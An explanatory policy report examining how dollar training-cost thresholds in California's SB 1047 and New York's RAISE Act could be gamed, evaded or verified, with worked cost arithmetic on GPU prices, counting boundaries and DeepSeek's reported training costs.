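# Gaming, evasion and verification of dollar training-cost thresholds for AI models

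## What is a training-cost threshold, and which laws have used one?

A training-cost threshold is a legal rule that imposes duties on an AI developer only if the cost of training one of its models, or its models together, exceeds a set dollar amount, usually $100 million. Legislators in California and New York wrote such thresholds into bills on "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at the time. Both bills required developers above the threshold to publish a safety protocol and report safety incidents to the state. Both also left the initial calculation of a model's cost to its developer, and a developer near the threshold has an interest in a low figure.

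Other laws count computation instead of money. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) gives the example of the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once the computation used to train it passes a set amount. The main test in California and New York covered a model only if it exceeded both an amount of computation and a sum of money.

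California's bill declares that the state should keep AI innovation open to academic researchers and startups as well as large companies. Adding a dollar threshold to the computation threshold serves that aim as computing gets cheaper. An amount of computation that only a very large company could afford in 2024 may fit a startup's budget some years later. With a computation threshold alone, the startup would then owe the same duties as the large company, but the added dollar threshold exempts it as long as it spends less than $100 million.

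### From computation to dollars

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that "compute" can mean either the hardware that runs an AI system or the amount of computation used to train one. Thresholds concern the amount, which is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. The article adds that training costs have risen steeply because developers' use of compute has grown faster than its unit price has fallen.

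Developers buy or rent time on chips rather than operations, and this time is measured in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one AI chip used for one hour. The number of operations it yields depends on the chip's peak speed and on utilisation, the share of that peak that a training run achieves. Utilisation is always below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other.

In pre-training, a model learns general patterns from a very large amount of text or other data. This process sets the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Fine-tuning then adjusts those weights with further data, usually far less than pre-training used. Development also involves much other work, including small experiments, failed runs, and runs that generate data for later use. The final training run is the one that produces the released model.

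With these terms in hand, the cost of a run is simple to write down:

cost = FLOP / (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The 3,600 converts seconds into hours. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. At an assumed 40% utilisation, each chip performs about 396 trillion useful operations a second, or 1.42 × 10^18 an hour. A run of 10^26 FLOP, the quantity that both bills named, therefore needs about 70 million GPU-hours. A cluster of 100,000 chips would finish it in roughly 29 days. At $2 per GPU-hour, it would cost $140 million.

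The utilisation and price are assumptions, and other values could also be reasonable. At these values, $100 million buys 50 million GPU-hours, or about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. Any run above 10^26 FLOP therefore costs well over $100 million, so every developer that meets the computation test also meets the dollar test. Once the cost per operation falls by more than about 29%, whether through cheaper rental, faster chips or better utilisation, a developer can pass 10^26 FLOP for less than $100 million.

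### The test in California's SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024) covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations if that computing power cost more than $100 million. The bill used the cost "as reasonably assessed by the developer", who had to calculate it from "the average market prices of cloud compute" at the start of training. The bill also covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million, calculated the same way.

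The price in this test is hypothetical. A company that owned its data centres, or rented chips at a steep discount, still had to value the run as though it had bought the time on the open cloud market. A favourable contract therefore does not by itself lower the legal cost, but the test raises the question of whose prices go into the average.

The California figure was even less firm because several duties applied before training began, including the safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down. A developer therefore had to decide whether it was covered when it had only a plan and a budget, and a plan can change during training.

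The legislature expected the thresholds to need updating. From 2026, the dollar amounts would have risen each year with California's consumer price index. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the computation figures by regulation, but the $100 million figure was set in the statute. If the agency had cut the main computation figure to, say, 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the dollar threshold would have determined which models were covered, because a run of that size costs about $70 million on the baseline assumptions.

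### The tests in New York's RAISE Act as passed

New York's lawmakers kept the structure but defined cost more narrowly. The version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, that passed both chambers in June 2025 defines "compute cost" as the cost of compute "used in the final training run of a model". Compute is priced at the average of "published market prices of cloud compute in the United States" at the start of training, again as reasonably assessed by whoever does the training. Experiments, failed runs and data generation are therefore excluded unless they form part of the final run. Salaries and payments for data are also excluded because they are not compute.

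The Act applies this definition in three dollar tests:

- A model is a "frontier model" if its training used more than 10^26 operations and its compute cost exceeded $100 million.
- A model made by knowledge distillation, which means training a smaller model with the help of a larger one or its outputs, is also a frontier model if the larger one met the $100 million test and the smaller one's own compute cost exceeded $5 million.
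- A developer is a "large developer", and owes duties, if it has trained at least one frontier model and has spent more than $100 million in aggregate compute costs on training frontier models.

The aggregate test counts only spending on frontier models, so a developer can avoid it by spreading its spending over many models that each fall below the frontier threshold. For example, a developer that trained ten separate models from scratch at $95 million each would spend $950 million and have no obligations under the Act. A developer with one model above the $100 million line meets the aggregate test automatically, so the test makes a difference only for a company whose frontier models are all distilled ones. If each cost $6 million, the company would come under the Act when it trained its seventeenth.

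The restriction to the final run came late. The New York State Assembly's *A. 6453*, the first print of the companion bill, counted compute "used in training a model" and priced it at average market prices. A revised New York State Senate print added "published" to the pricing rule but still counted all compute used in training. The timeline in *New York S 6953*, a page from PRIA's legislation tracker, dates that print to June 3, 2025, and the final one to June 9, three days before the vote. The final print inserted "the final training run", moved the $5 million figure from the definition of a large developer into the distillation test, and dropped a yearly independent audit.

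The Act does not define "final training run" or say which published prices a developer should average, and the calculated compute cost depends on both. It also does not say what makes an assessment reasonable. A developer acting in good faith could therefore arrive at several different figures for one model. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, called its definition of compute cost "as clear and generous as one could hope". The definition is generous, but these gaps make it hard to call it clear.

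A reader who commented on Mowshowitz's post pointed out a different weakness. Because the main test joins its two conditions with "and", it would not cover a model that used 10^26 operations and cost $99 million. The reader expected this gap to become easier to exploit as hardware gets cheaper. The baseline supports this, since with the same chips and utilisation the gap is absent at $2 an hour but appears below about $1.42. It is less clear that the gap is a loophole, because a dollar test is meant to give developers relief as prices fall. However, the relief goes to any developer that can show a low figure, and that may be a very large company.

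### What became of the two tests

Neither test is in force. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and on September 29, 2025, he signed a successor, SB 53, which has no training-cost test. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, SB 53 defines a frontier model by computation alone (more than 10^26 operations) and reserves its heavier duties for developers whose gross revenues, including those of their affiliates, exceed $500 million a year.

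New York's governor can sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will amend it afterwards. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes how Governor Kathy Hochul did this. She reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law. She and the sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, then agreed on a version that follows California's law in most respects. Hochul signed the original act on December 19, 2025, and the amendment on March 27, 2026.

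The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals and replaces the earlier article. It defines a frontier model as a broadly trained general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) as well as the original run. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Neither definition now mentions cost, although a National Law Review summary written before the amendment passed lists the new revenue figure alongside the old $100 million cost test as though both would apply.

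Gluck notes that the change to a revenue test could bring in a different group of companies. A young laboratory that has raised billions from investors, spent $300 million on a training run and sold almost nothing would have been a large developer under the 2025 text. Under the 2026 text it is only a frontier developer, with lighter duties, while an established firm with large sales from other businesses gets the heavier duties as soon as it trains one model above 10^26 operations. Revenue does have a practical advantage, because companies already keep audited accounts of it, whereas nobody keeps audited accounts of what a training run would have cost at average cloud prices.

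It is unclear whether New York's cost test ever had legal force. The 2025 act was to take effect on March 19, 2026, the ninetieth day after it became law, and Hochul signed the amendment eight days later. According to its title, the New York State Assembly's *A. 9449* (2026), the amendment's twin in the other chamber, also changes the "effectiveness" of the 2025 act, so the answer depends on how that clause treats those eight days. The answer makes little practical difference, because enforcement starts in January 2027, under the revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a law firm's guide. Neither state has an enforcement history for its cost test, and claims about how developers would evade one rest on the wording of the bills, arithmetic, and experience with other kinds of threshold.

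Bills elsewhere may still include a cost test, though the evidence is thin. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* lists Michigan's House Bill 4668 of 2025 among measures that depend on development costs and computational resources. But the list includes measures triggered by computation alone, and inclusion does not establish that the Michigan bill sets a dollar threshold or is still pending. In Congress, the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft dated June 2, calls for licensed outside bodies to audit frontier developers. Whether training cost matters there depends on how the draft defines a frontier developer.

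### Planning, aggressive reading and false reporting

People use "gaming" for several kinds of conduct that the law treats very differently. The developer of the baseline run, which takes 70 million GPU-hours and costs $140 million, might want to stay outside the RAISE Act as passed.

A developer could stop the training run at 9.9 × 10^25 operations. Its model would be slightly weaker, but the developer would have no duties because the model would not meet the computation test. This is lawful planning, because the developer has changed what it does and the rule as written does not cover what it did. Legislators may dislike the result, but they may even have encouraged it.

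The developer could instead complete the run and argue about the wording of the threshold. Suppose it reads "average published market prices" to include the advertised rates for multi-year commitments, which are lower than the rates for renting by the hour. It then arrives at $1.40 per GPU-hour and a total cost of $98 million. This is aggressive reading, which changes the interpretation of the text but not the facts. A court could accept the interpretation, or could find that no reasonable person would assess the cost that way.

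A developer could also lie by recording 45 million GPU-hours when it used 70 million, which would put its reported cost at $90 million at the ordinary price of $2 per GPU-hour. This is false reporting, and it is unlawful under any reading of the statute.

One way to tell them apart is to ask what would happen if the attorney general had complete and accurate records of the run. The planner would have nothing to fear, the aggressive reader would face a dispute about law, and the false reporter would be exposed. They also require different remedies. Only a change in the rule can stop planning, however good the auditing is, and a clearer definition won't stop a company that is prepared to falsify its logs. The boundaries blur when a developer adopts a doubtful reading and then conceals the facts that would let anyone question it, because that moves some way from argument towards deceit.

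The RAISE Act as passed was weak against false statements about cost. It prohibited large developers from making knowingly false or materially misleading statements in, or regarding, the documents required by its transparency section, but none of those documents had to state the compute cost. A developer that placed itself below the threshold had nothing to file, so a false cost figure might never have appeared in a document the prohibition covered. The attorney general would have had to discover the true cost by other means and then sue the developer for failing to publish a safety protocol.

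## How far can the assumed price of computing time move the reported cost?

A data centre's logs record chip counts and training times, but the price per GPU-hour is an assumption. Each ten-cent change in that price changes the cost of the baseline run by $7 million. At $2, the price DeepSeek assumed when it published a training cost for its V3 model, the run costs $140 million. The cost falls below $100 million at about $1.42.

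Whether a developer could defend $1.42 depends on what H100 time sells for, and that varies enormously with how the buyer pays for it.

### What an hour on an H100 costs

On-demand rental, by the hour and without commitment, is the most visible price and usually the highest. *Spotlight* (2026), a paper on training with spare cloud chips, averaged the June 2026 list prices of Amazon, Google and Microsoft at $10.08 per GPU-hour. Smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips charge much less. *AquiLLM* (2026) lists September 2026 rates of about $2 to $3.50 at these specialists, against $7 to $11 at the large clouds. The specialist Nebius is above that range, and raised its H100 rate from $3.85 to $4.50 on October 1, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. The baseline run would cost $708 million at the large clouds' average and $140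 million at the cheapest specialist rate.

Developers of frontier models rarely buy this way. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip-market research firm SemiAnalysis, describes AI laboratories signing four- or five-year contracts for very large clusters. The firm's index for one-year H100 contracts stood at $1.70 in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. According to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the middle half of one-year prices ran from $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025. At $1.45 the baseline run costs $102 million, and raising utilisation from 40% to 41% would bring it below the threshold. A quarter of prices were lower still, so some buyers probably did pay $1.42 that autumn. But that price was in the bottom quarter of the market, and both bills specified an average price.

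Spot rental is cheap because the provider can take the chips back at short notice. The *Spotlight* average for spot H100s was $2.87, less than a third of the on-demand figure. *RLBoost* (2025) found a wider gap within one company: Amazon charged about $8.25 per chip for a standard eight-chip machine and $1.76 for a single spot chip. *RLBoost* also notes that chips rented singly have too little bandwidth between them to be much use for distributed training. A developer that priced a frontier run at $1.76 would therefore be using a real published price, but for machines that could not have done the run.

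A company that owns its chips pays no rent, so it has to calculate an hourly cost per chip from the purchase price and running costs. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) assumes that a $400,000 eight-chip server keeps 10% of its value, adds electricity, and gets $1.89 an hour, almost the same as the $1.87 at which H100s were listed on the rental marketplace Vast.ai. *Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026) uses a server price of $285,000 but adds networking, interest, maintenance and hosting, and gets $2.40 before electricity.

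Both results depend heavily on accounting choices. The $2.40 assumes that the chips are busy 70% of the time, so the price of each working hour includes a share of the cost of idle hours. At 90% the figure falls to $1.90, and at 50% it rises to $3.40. The length of the chips' useful life matters even more. On the $400,000 server, each chip loses $45,000 in value, which comes to $1.71 an hour over three years and $0.86 over six. A six-year life would put the baseline run at $60 million before electricity. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian news report on rental prices, describes a dispute between companies that favour a longer life and others that think about three years is correct.

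### A cheaper hour or a faster run

Computing with shorter, less exact numbers can also bring a run's cost below the dollar threshold. The H100 has an 8-bit mode that nearly doubles its throughput, according to the vendor guide *h100 gpu cloud where to rent complete pricing guide for 2026* (2026). Suppose that the peak speed doubles and utilisation slips from 40% to 35% because the chips spend more of their time waiting for data. The run then needs about 40 million GPU-hours and costs $80 million at $2 per hour. It still exceeds 10^26 operations, since the bills count operations regardless of precision, but it no longer meets the dollar test.

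Training with less exact numbers shortens the run and uses fewer chip-hours, but the developer's engineers have to rewrite training code and accept some risk that the lower precision will spoil the run. Lowering the assumed price from $2 to $1.40 may take only a spreadsheet edit, and it doesn't reduce the chip-hours used.

The two changes also reinforce each other. At 8-bit precision the break-even price rises to about $2.49, in the middle of the prices buyers have recently paid. The table shows what the same 10^26 operations cost at several of these prices.

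| H100 price | Per GPU-hour | Run at 16-bit (70.2m hours) | Run at 8-bit (40.1m hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large clouds, on-demand, June 2026 (*Spotlight*) | $10.08 | $708m | $404m |
| Nebius, on-demand, October 2026 (Asianet Newsable) | $4.50 | $316m | $181m |
| Large clouds, spot, June 2026 (*Spotlight*) | $2.87 | $202m | $115m |
| Owned, before electricity (*Who Pays for Thinking?*) | $2.40 | $169m | $96m |
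| One-year contract, March 2026 (SemiAnalysis) | $2.35 | $165m | $94m |
| Owned, with electricity (*Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*) | $1.89 | $133m | $76m |
| One-year contract, October 2025 (SemiAnalysis) | $1.70 | $119m | $68m |

None of these prices brings the cost of the 16-bit run below $100 million. To get there, a developer would need a price from the bottom of the contract market, or a long depreciation period for its own chips. For the 8-bit run, the choice of price determines whether the law applies. The assumed price is therefore most open to abuse when a run's cost is already fairly close to the threshold, which is also when a developer has the most reason to look for a lower figure.

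### What "average market price" leaves open

The average that both bills required is a weak safeguard against picking the cheapest quote, because the developer still chooses which quotes to average.

An unweighted average across providers depends on how many of each type are included. One large cloud at $10.08 and one marketplace at $1.87 average $5.98. At the same prices, one large cloud and thirteen marketplaces average $2.46, which puts the 8-bit run at $99 million. Weighting by sales would fix this, but providers do not publish their sales by chip and contract. Professional indexes also differ in how they select and weight prices. The SemiAnalysis composite takes at most one price per provider each hour, gives the large clouds more weight, and blends in survey data on contracts. It stood at $2.82 for January 2026. *Какая амортизация GPU?* reports a figure of just under $2 for the same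 chip that month from the index firm Silicon Data. The baseline run costs about $198 million at the SemiAnalysis price and just under $140 million at the Silicon Data price.

New York's requirement that the prices be published creates another difficulty. SemiAnalysis explains that most rental volume trades on privately negotiated contracts of six months or longer, and that posted prices may not be what anyone pays. The prices most typical of a frontier developer are therefore the hardest to find in public. Read strictly, the requirement favoured list prices, which are high and so would have covered more developers. A developer could argue that a published index of contract prices also counts as a published price, and this argument has been stronger since SemiAnalysis began releasing its one-year index free of charge in 2026. Posted rates are also hardly market prices when nobody can rent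 the chips, and the SemiAnalysis price history marks on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026.

The reported cost also depends on the type of chip. In 2024 Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, relayed a rough calculation by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^26 operations would cost $70 million, or $110 million on the older A100. If the law means the price of the chip the developer used, a company with old chips can cross the threshold while a rival does the same training on new ones and stays below it. If it means the price of computing in general, somebody has to choose a representative chip.

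Some chips have no obvious price. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and rents out some of them but has never sold one. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives two estimates for the value of the fourth version: about $2,200 based on manufacturing costs, and about $12,100 based on the price of a GPU with the same performance. It uses their geometric mean, roughly $5,200. That is a reasonable choice for research, but a developer that wanted to report a lower cost could defend the $2,200 figure. Any company that trained on a custom chip it never rented out would face the same problem, since it would have to base the chip's price on that of another chip and argue that the two were comparable.

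### Choosing the start date

Both bills fixed the price at the start of training, so a developer could work out whether it would cross the threshold before it spent the money. An earlier draft of California's bill, which Mowshowitz quotes, had the developer assess the price "at the time of training", so the price for a long run would not have been settled until the run ended.

But a developer can still choose when training starts, and so which price applies. On the one-year contract index, the same 16-bit run costs $119 million if it starts in October 2025 and $165 million if it starts in March 2026, and the 8-bit run goes from $68 million to $94 million. A developer can lower its reported cost by dating the start early when prices are rising, as they were for most of 2026, and by waiting when they are falling. Few companies would hold back a model for months to escape a reporting duty, because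 delay is a disadvantage in a competitive industry. Dating the start early may carry no such disadvantage, because the bills do not define the start of training. A developer could point to a short preliminary run in a month when prices were low and treat the main run as its continuation.

How much the date matters depends on the index. The SemiAnalysis one-year contract price rose by 38% between October and March, but the same firm's composite fell from $2.84 to $2.80. A developer free to choose both the index and the date could pick the combination that gave the lowest reported cost. Averaging the price over the year before training would remove most of the gain from choosing a month, and the developer would still know in advance where it stood relative to the threshold.

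### Market price against actual cost

Another rule would count what the developer spent, regardless of market prices. Cottier and colleagues, working largely at the research institute Epoch AI, compared rules close to these two on the same models.

The researchers' ownership method starts with the purchase price of the chips and servers and adds about 23% for the network that connects them. It then depreciates the hardware at the rate newer chips improve, so that after a year it is worth 72% of its original cost. The cost of a training run is the value the hardware loses during the run, plus electricity. The rental method multiplies the same chip-hours by a cloud price. The researchers usually used the rate for a three-year commitment, because the quotes they requested from cloud companies were well below list price.

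Rental costs were about twice ownership costs on average. For BLOOM-176B, an openly released multilingual model, the estimates were $1.99 million for rental and $0.8 million for ownership, a ratio of about 2.5. For Meta's OPT-175B, they were $1.5 million and $0.7 million, a ratio of about 2.1. The researchers could find independent evidence of the true cost only for these two models, and it does not consistently favour either method. The cost estimated from BLOOM's grant and energy records is about $1.2 million, which is closer to the ownership estimate, while the cost estimated from OPT's training log is $1.98 million, which is above both estimates.

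The two methods gave similar growth rates for costs, 2.4 and 2.5 times a year, so the choice between them hardly matters for tracking the industry. But a legal threshold applies to one model at a time, and a factor of two can decide whether a model crosses it. A model that costs $60 million on the ownership method costs $120 million on the rental one. Cottier and colleagues warn that public rental prices are less reliable for individual models whose developer owns its hardware or has a special partnership with a cloud company. They recommend the ownership method for frontier models where the data allow it.

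That is good advice for economists, but I doubt that it carries over to law.

 

The ownership method prices H100s bought at $50,000 each at about $2.26 an hour when new and $1.19 two years later. At those rates, the baseline run would cost $159 million on a new cluster and $83 million on the same cluster two years later, before electricity. Market rents, however, may rise as chips age. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites an analysis by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in which H100 rents rose 35% in 2026, and rents for every chip the firm tracked were 9% to 143% above what steady six-year depreciation would predict. A rule based on book value would have assigned H100s a lower hourly cost while renters were paying more for them.

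### Owners, investors and subsidies

A more serious weakness of an actual-cost rule is that some developers do not buy computing from an unrelated seller. For example, four companies could each use 70.2 million H100-hours on identical runs.

Suppose four developers use the same amount of computing time. The first rents it on a one-year contract at $2.35 per chip-hour and pays $165 million. The second, a cloud company, trains on its own chips, writes them off over six years, and records $60 million plus electricity. The third, a startup part-owned by a cloud company, buys time from that company at $1.20 per chip-hour and pays $84 million. The fourth has a government allocation and pays nothing. Under an actual-cost rule, only the first developer, which has no powerful backer, is above $100 million.

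The startup's $1.20 is a related-party price, meaning one agreed between companies with ownership or investment ties. Between unrelated companies, the seller's interest in a higher price keeps the figure from being set artificially low. An investor can accept a low price for computing and take its return in shares instead, so neither side loses by recording a low price. Investment paid in computing credits makes the cost even harder to determine. If the investor values its credits at list price, $100 million of them buys fewer than 10 million hours at $10.08 an hour, and the recorded cost is too high. If the startup argues that it spent credits and no cash, the recorded cost is zero. An actual-cost rule would need a provision for each of these arrangements, and lawyers would then look for arrangements it didn't cover.

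Subsidised computing is common in research. *AquiLLM* reports running its system on an H100 from a grant-funded public allocation, at no direct charge, but notes that the allocation was finite. In a milder case from China, the market-price service SMM reports in *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* that a university charged 1.2 yuan an hour for a consumer graphics chip that a commercial platform rented out at 1.92 yuan. SMM attributes the 38% gap to differences in cost structure and subsidy, and advises against comparing the two prices directly.

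Under a market-price rule, all four runs have the same legal cost, whoever owns the chips or pays for them. Mowshowitz welcomed a similar provision in SB 1047, which based damages on average compute prices instead of the developer's claimed cost, as a way to avoid "Hollywood Accounting". The term refers to the film industry's habit of arranging costs among related companies to suit the studio. New York's rule strengthens the protection by requiring published prices, which keeps private discounts out of the average. The developer can still choose among public prices, but this gives it much less freedom than setting its own.

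### The price of a market-price rule

The protection makes the legal cost less accurate. A company that owns efficient data centres may spend $60 million on a run with a legal cost of $120 million or more. That may be acceptable if the threshold is meant as a rough measure of a model's scale. It is harder to justify if the threshold is meant to spare companies that cannot afford compliance, because the legal cost no longer shows what the company could afford. Higher demand for chips from others can also push a developer over the threshold. If H100 rents rise by 35%, the legal cost of a planned run rises from $80 million to $108 million, even if the developer bought all its hardware years earlier.

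The rule also means that an auditor cannot check the price against an invoice, as they could with an actual payment. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* accepts estimates based on the market value of computing, likening them to the "fair value" estimates that companies already make in their financial accounts. It would have developers document and justify each estimate, and it suggests that regulators publish approved methods and tolerable margins of error. The paper would also let either cost or computation alone trigger duties, so a low price could not exempt a run above 10^26 operations. However, this would remove the relief that the California and New York bills gave to developers as computing became cheaper.

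A simpler fix would be for the regulator to publish a monthly reference price for each common chip, with a conversion for the others. This would remove most of the room for argument about providers, contract lengths and weights. But the industry would have to trust the reference price, and financial markets are finding it difficult to produce one that is trusted. CME Group (2026), which runs derivatives exchanges, planned an October 5 launch for futures contracts on H100 and B200 rental prices, using Silicon Data's indexes. In CME's announcement, Silicon Data's chief executive, Carmen Li, said that buyers of identical capacity "could pay wildly different prices". Li had a commercial interest in promoting a benchmark, but the spread in published rates supports her claim.

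The launch was delayed. Campbell, in *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*, reported that the contracts would not have approval from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal regulator, by early October. *美期貨交易委員會延後核准算力期貨 交易所受挫*, a Taiwanese report from 聯合新聞網 that relays the Financial Times, said the commission had extended its review by at least 60 days. When the commission asked for public comment in August, it raised the possibility of manipulation, since rental prices are opaque and a small group of suppliers controls them. The problem would be worse for a training-cost threshold, because some of those suppliers train frontier models themselves. A cloud company is unlikely to cut all its prices just to lower the legal cost of one model, but it could more cheaply post a low rate for a service with almost no capacity behind it. A reference price would therefore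 have to be based on completed transactions, and the regulator would need the power to collect data on them.

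## Which parts of a model's development can be left out of the count?

A developer has to decide which GPU-hours to count, even if everyone agrees on the price of each hour. New York's 2025 text counted only the final training run, but at the three companies with usable figures, computing for other development work cost several times as much as the final runs.

### How much spending falls outside the final run

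Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 computing costs from documents that investors received and journalists saw. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models for users), and $1 billion for research, which was one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed the cost was spread over two years, so it counted $2 billion of research computing in 2024. Because it did not know how OpenAI separates research from training, it added the two and estimated about $5 billion for research and development (R&D).

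Epoch then estimated the cost of the final runs behind the models that OpenAI released or announced between about April 2024 and March 2025. The largest was GPT-4.5, for which it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the total cost of these runs at about $500 million, or 9.6% of R&D compute spending. The investor documents included projections for the last quarter of 2024. The two-year assumption is a guess, but it makes little difference, since the share would be about 8% if OpenAI spread its research costs over three years.

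Denain and Wu repeated the exercise for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their R&D computing costs when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. The MiniMax share is uncertain because it depends on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers the share to about 12%, but this is too low because the total still includes the cost of the research behind them.

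Both companies therefore spent more than $100 million on R&D computing within a year, while their final runs cost roughly $32 million and $27 million. Under a test based on dollars alone, whether the law applied to them would depend on what was counted. It would make no difference for GPT-4.5, whose final run cost about $130 million even at the low end of every range. The choice matters most to a developer whose final runs cost somewhat less than $100 million. If they cost $95 million, its R&D computing would cost about $420 million at MiniMax's ratio and $990 million at OpenAI's.

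The final training run can also use less computation even when development as a whole uses more. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less computation in its final run than GPT-4.5 did, but probably more in total once experiments are included. OpenAI's R&D computing costs were projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

### Fair boundaries and loopholes

The count can fairly leave out spending that gives little information about the model or that nobody could measure consistently. But an exclusion becomes a loophole when a developer can move useful work into it.

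Leaving out reinforcement learning would be the most obvious loophole, because this training changes the weights of the released model. New York's 2025 act did not define the final run, so a developer could have argued that the term meant pre-training alone. The training left out under that reading can greatly improve a model. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that applying reinforcement learning to the base version of DeepSeek-V3, which produced R1-Zero, raised the score on a mathematics competition for American high-school students from 15.6% to 77.9%. This took less than 4% of the GPU-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3.

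Reinforcement learning is also expensive per operation, because the model has to generate answers before it can learn from them, and chips run at lower utilisation when generating text. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% utilisation for this stage, against 15% to 35% for pre-training. At $2 per GPU-hour, 10^25 operations cost $56 million at 10% utilisation and $14 million at the 40% assumed for the baseline run. A dollar test therefore gives reinforcement learning more weight than a computation test does, if the definition includes it. Even if it does, the total may be a poor guide to capability. Epoch AI warns that if later training stages keep producing large gains for little computation, a future model could stay far below existing thresholds and still exceed the capabilities they were meant to catch.

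Synthetic data is training material that a model generates. A developer can have a model attempt a million problems, keep the correct solutions and train the next model on them. Reinforcement learning is similar, since the model produces answers and learns from the good ones. If the law counts the cost of reinforcement learning but not of data generation, the developer can lower its counted cost by doing more of the work as data generation, before the final run starts.

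Human-made data raises the opposite problem, because it costs a lot of money but uses no computation. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* points out that a developer can change a project's balance of cost and computation by choosing between human and machine-generated data. Under a test limited to computing costs, payments to human experts never count. Buying human data to lower the cost counted under the law is still an unattractive way to avoid it, because the developer has to pay for the data. Excluding these payments is fair if the threshold is meant to measure the scale of computation, but harder to defend if it is meant to measure what a company can afford.

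Whether a discarded run should count depends on why it was discarded. A run that fails because of faulty hardware adds nothing to the released model, and counting it would make a developer's legal position depend partly on luck. But suppose a developer trains five versions of a model at $30 million each and releases the best. Excluding the other four runs would count only $30 million of the $150 million spent to find that version. This loophole would be tempting because developers already normally train several versions and choose among them.

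Experiments are harder to classify. A large trial run that tests the design of one planned model is part of that model's cost. A small experiment on a general technique may benefit every model the company trains for years, so there is a good case for leaving it out. Tests that help a developer choose between versions of a model are part of development and should count. There is also a good case for leaving out tests for dangerous capabilities, because the law should encourage them.

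A cost threshold can reasonably exclude staff costs. Researchers often work on several models at once, and their pay depends on competition for their skills as well as on the size of the project. Even *Practical Principles*, which recommends counting nearly everything else, leaves human labour out of its definition of development.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million figure

The best-known example of a narrow count comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, and cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Pre-training accounted for nearly all of this. It used 14.8 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) and took less than two months on a cluster of 2,048 chips.

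The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report says that its $5.6 million figure covers only the "official training" and excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a design to measure how much that part contributes. DeepSeek was therefore open about what it left out, and the figure is reasonable for the training it covers, but it was not an estimate of what V3 cost to develop.

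*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* objects that DeepSeek's reported $5.6 million for V3 also left out the cost of training R1, a stronger reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled to improve V3. The paper concludes that the true cost was "much greater". At the time DeepSeek had not published R1's cost, so nobody outside the company could check this.

The supplement to Guo and colleagues' September 2025 article in *Nature* gave the cost of training DeepSeek-R1 from its base model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported it as $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model. The updated preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), breaks down the $294,000 using the same price as the base model's figure, $2 per GPU-hour, so the two costs can be added.

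| Work | H800 hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3 extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3 post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Data for fine-tuning R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

Adding everything DeepSeek reported for R1 raises the cost by about 5%, which is a long way from "much greater".

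The order in which DeepSeek built the models makes the comparison less exact. DeepSeek pre-trained V3's base model first and later trained the published R1 on top of it. The published R1 was also trained on data produced for and by the finished V3, so it cannot have been V3's teacher. The V3 report describes the teacher as "an internal DeepSeek-R1 model", presumably an earlier version, whose cost the published table may not include. If DeepSeek built that version on V3's base model, the $5.6 million already covers the most expensive part of the teacher, but if it used an older model, the cost of pre-training that model is missing.

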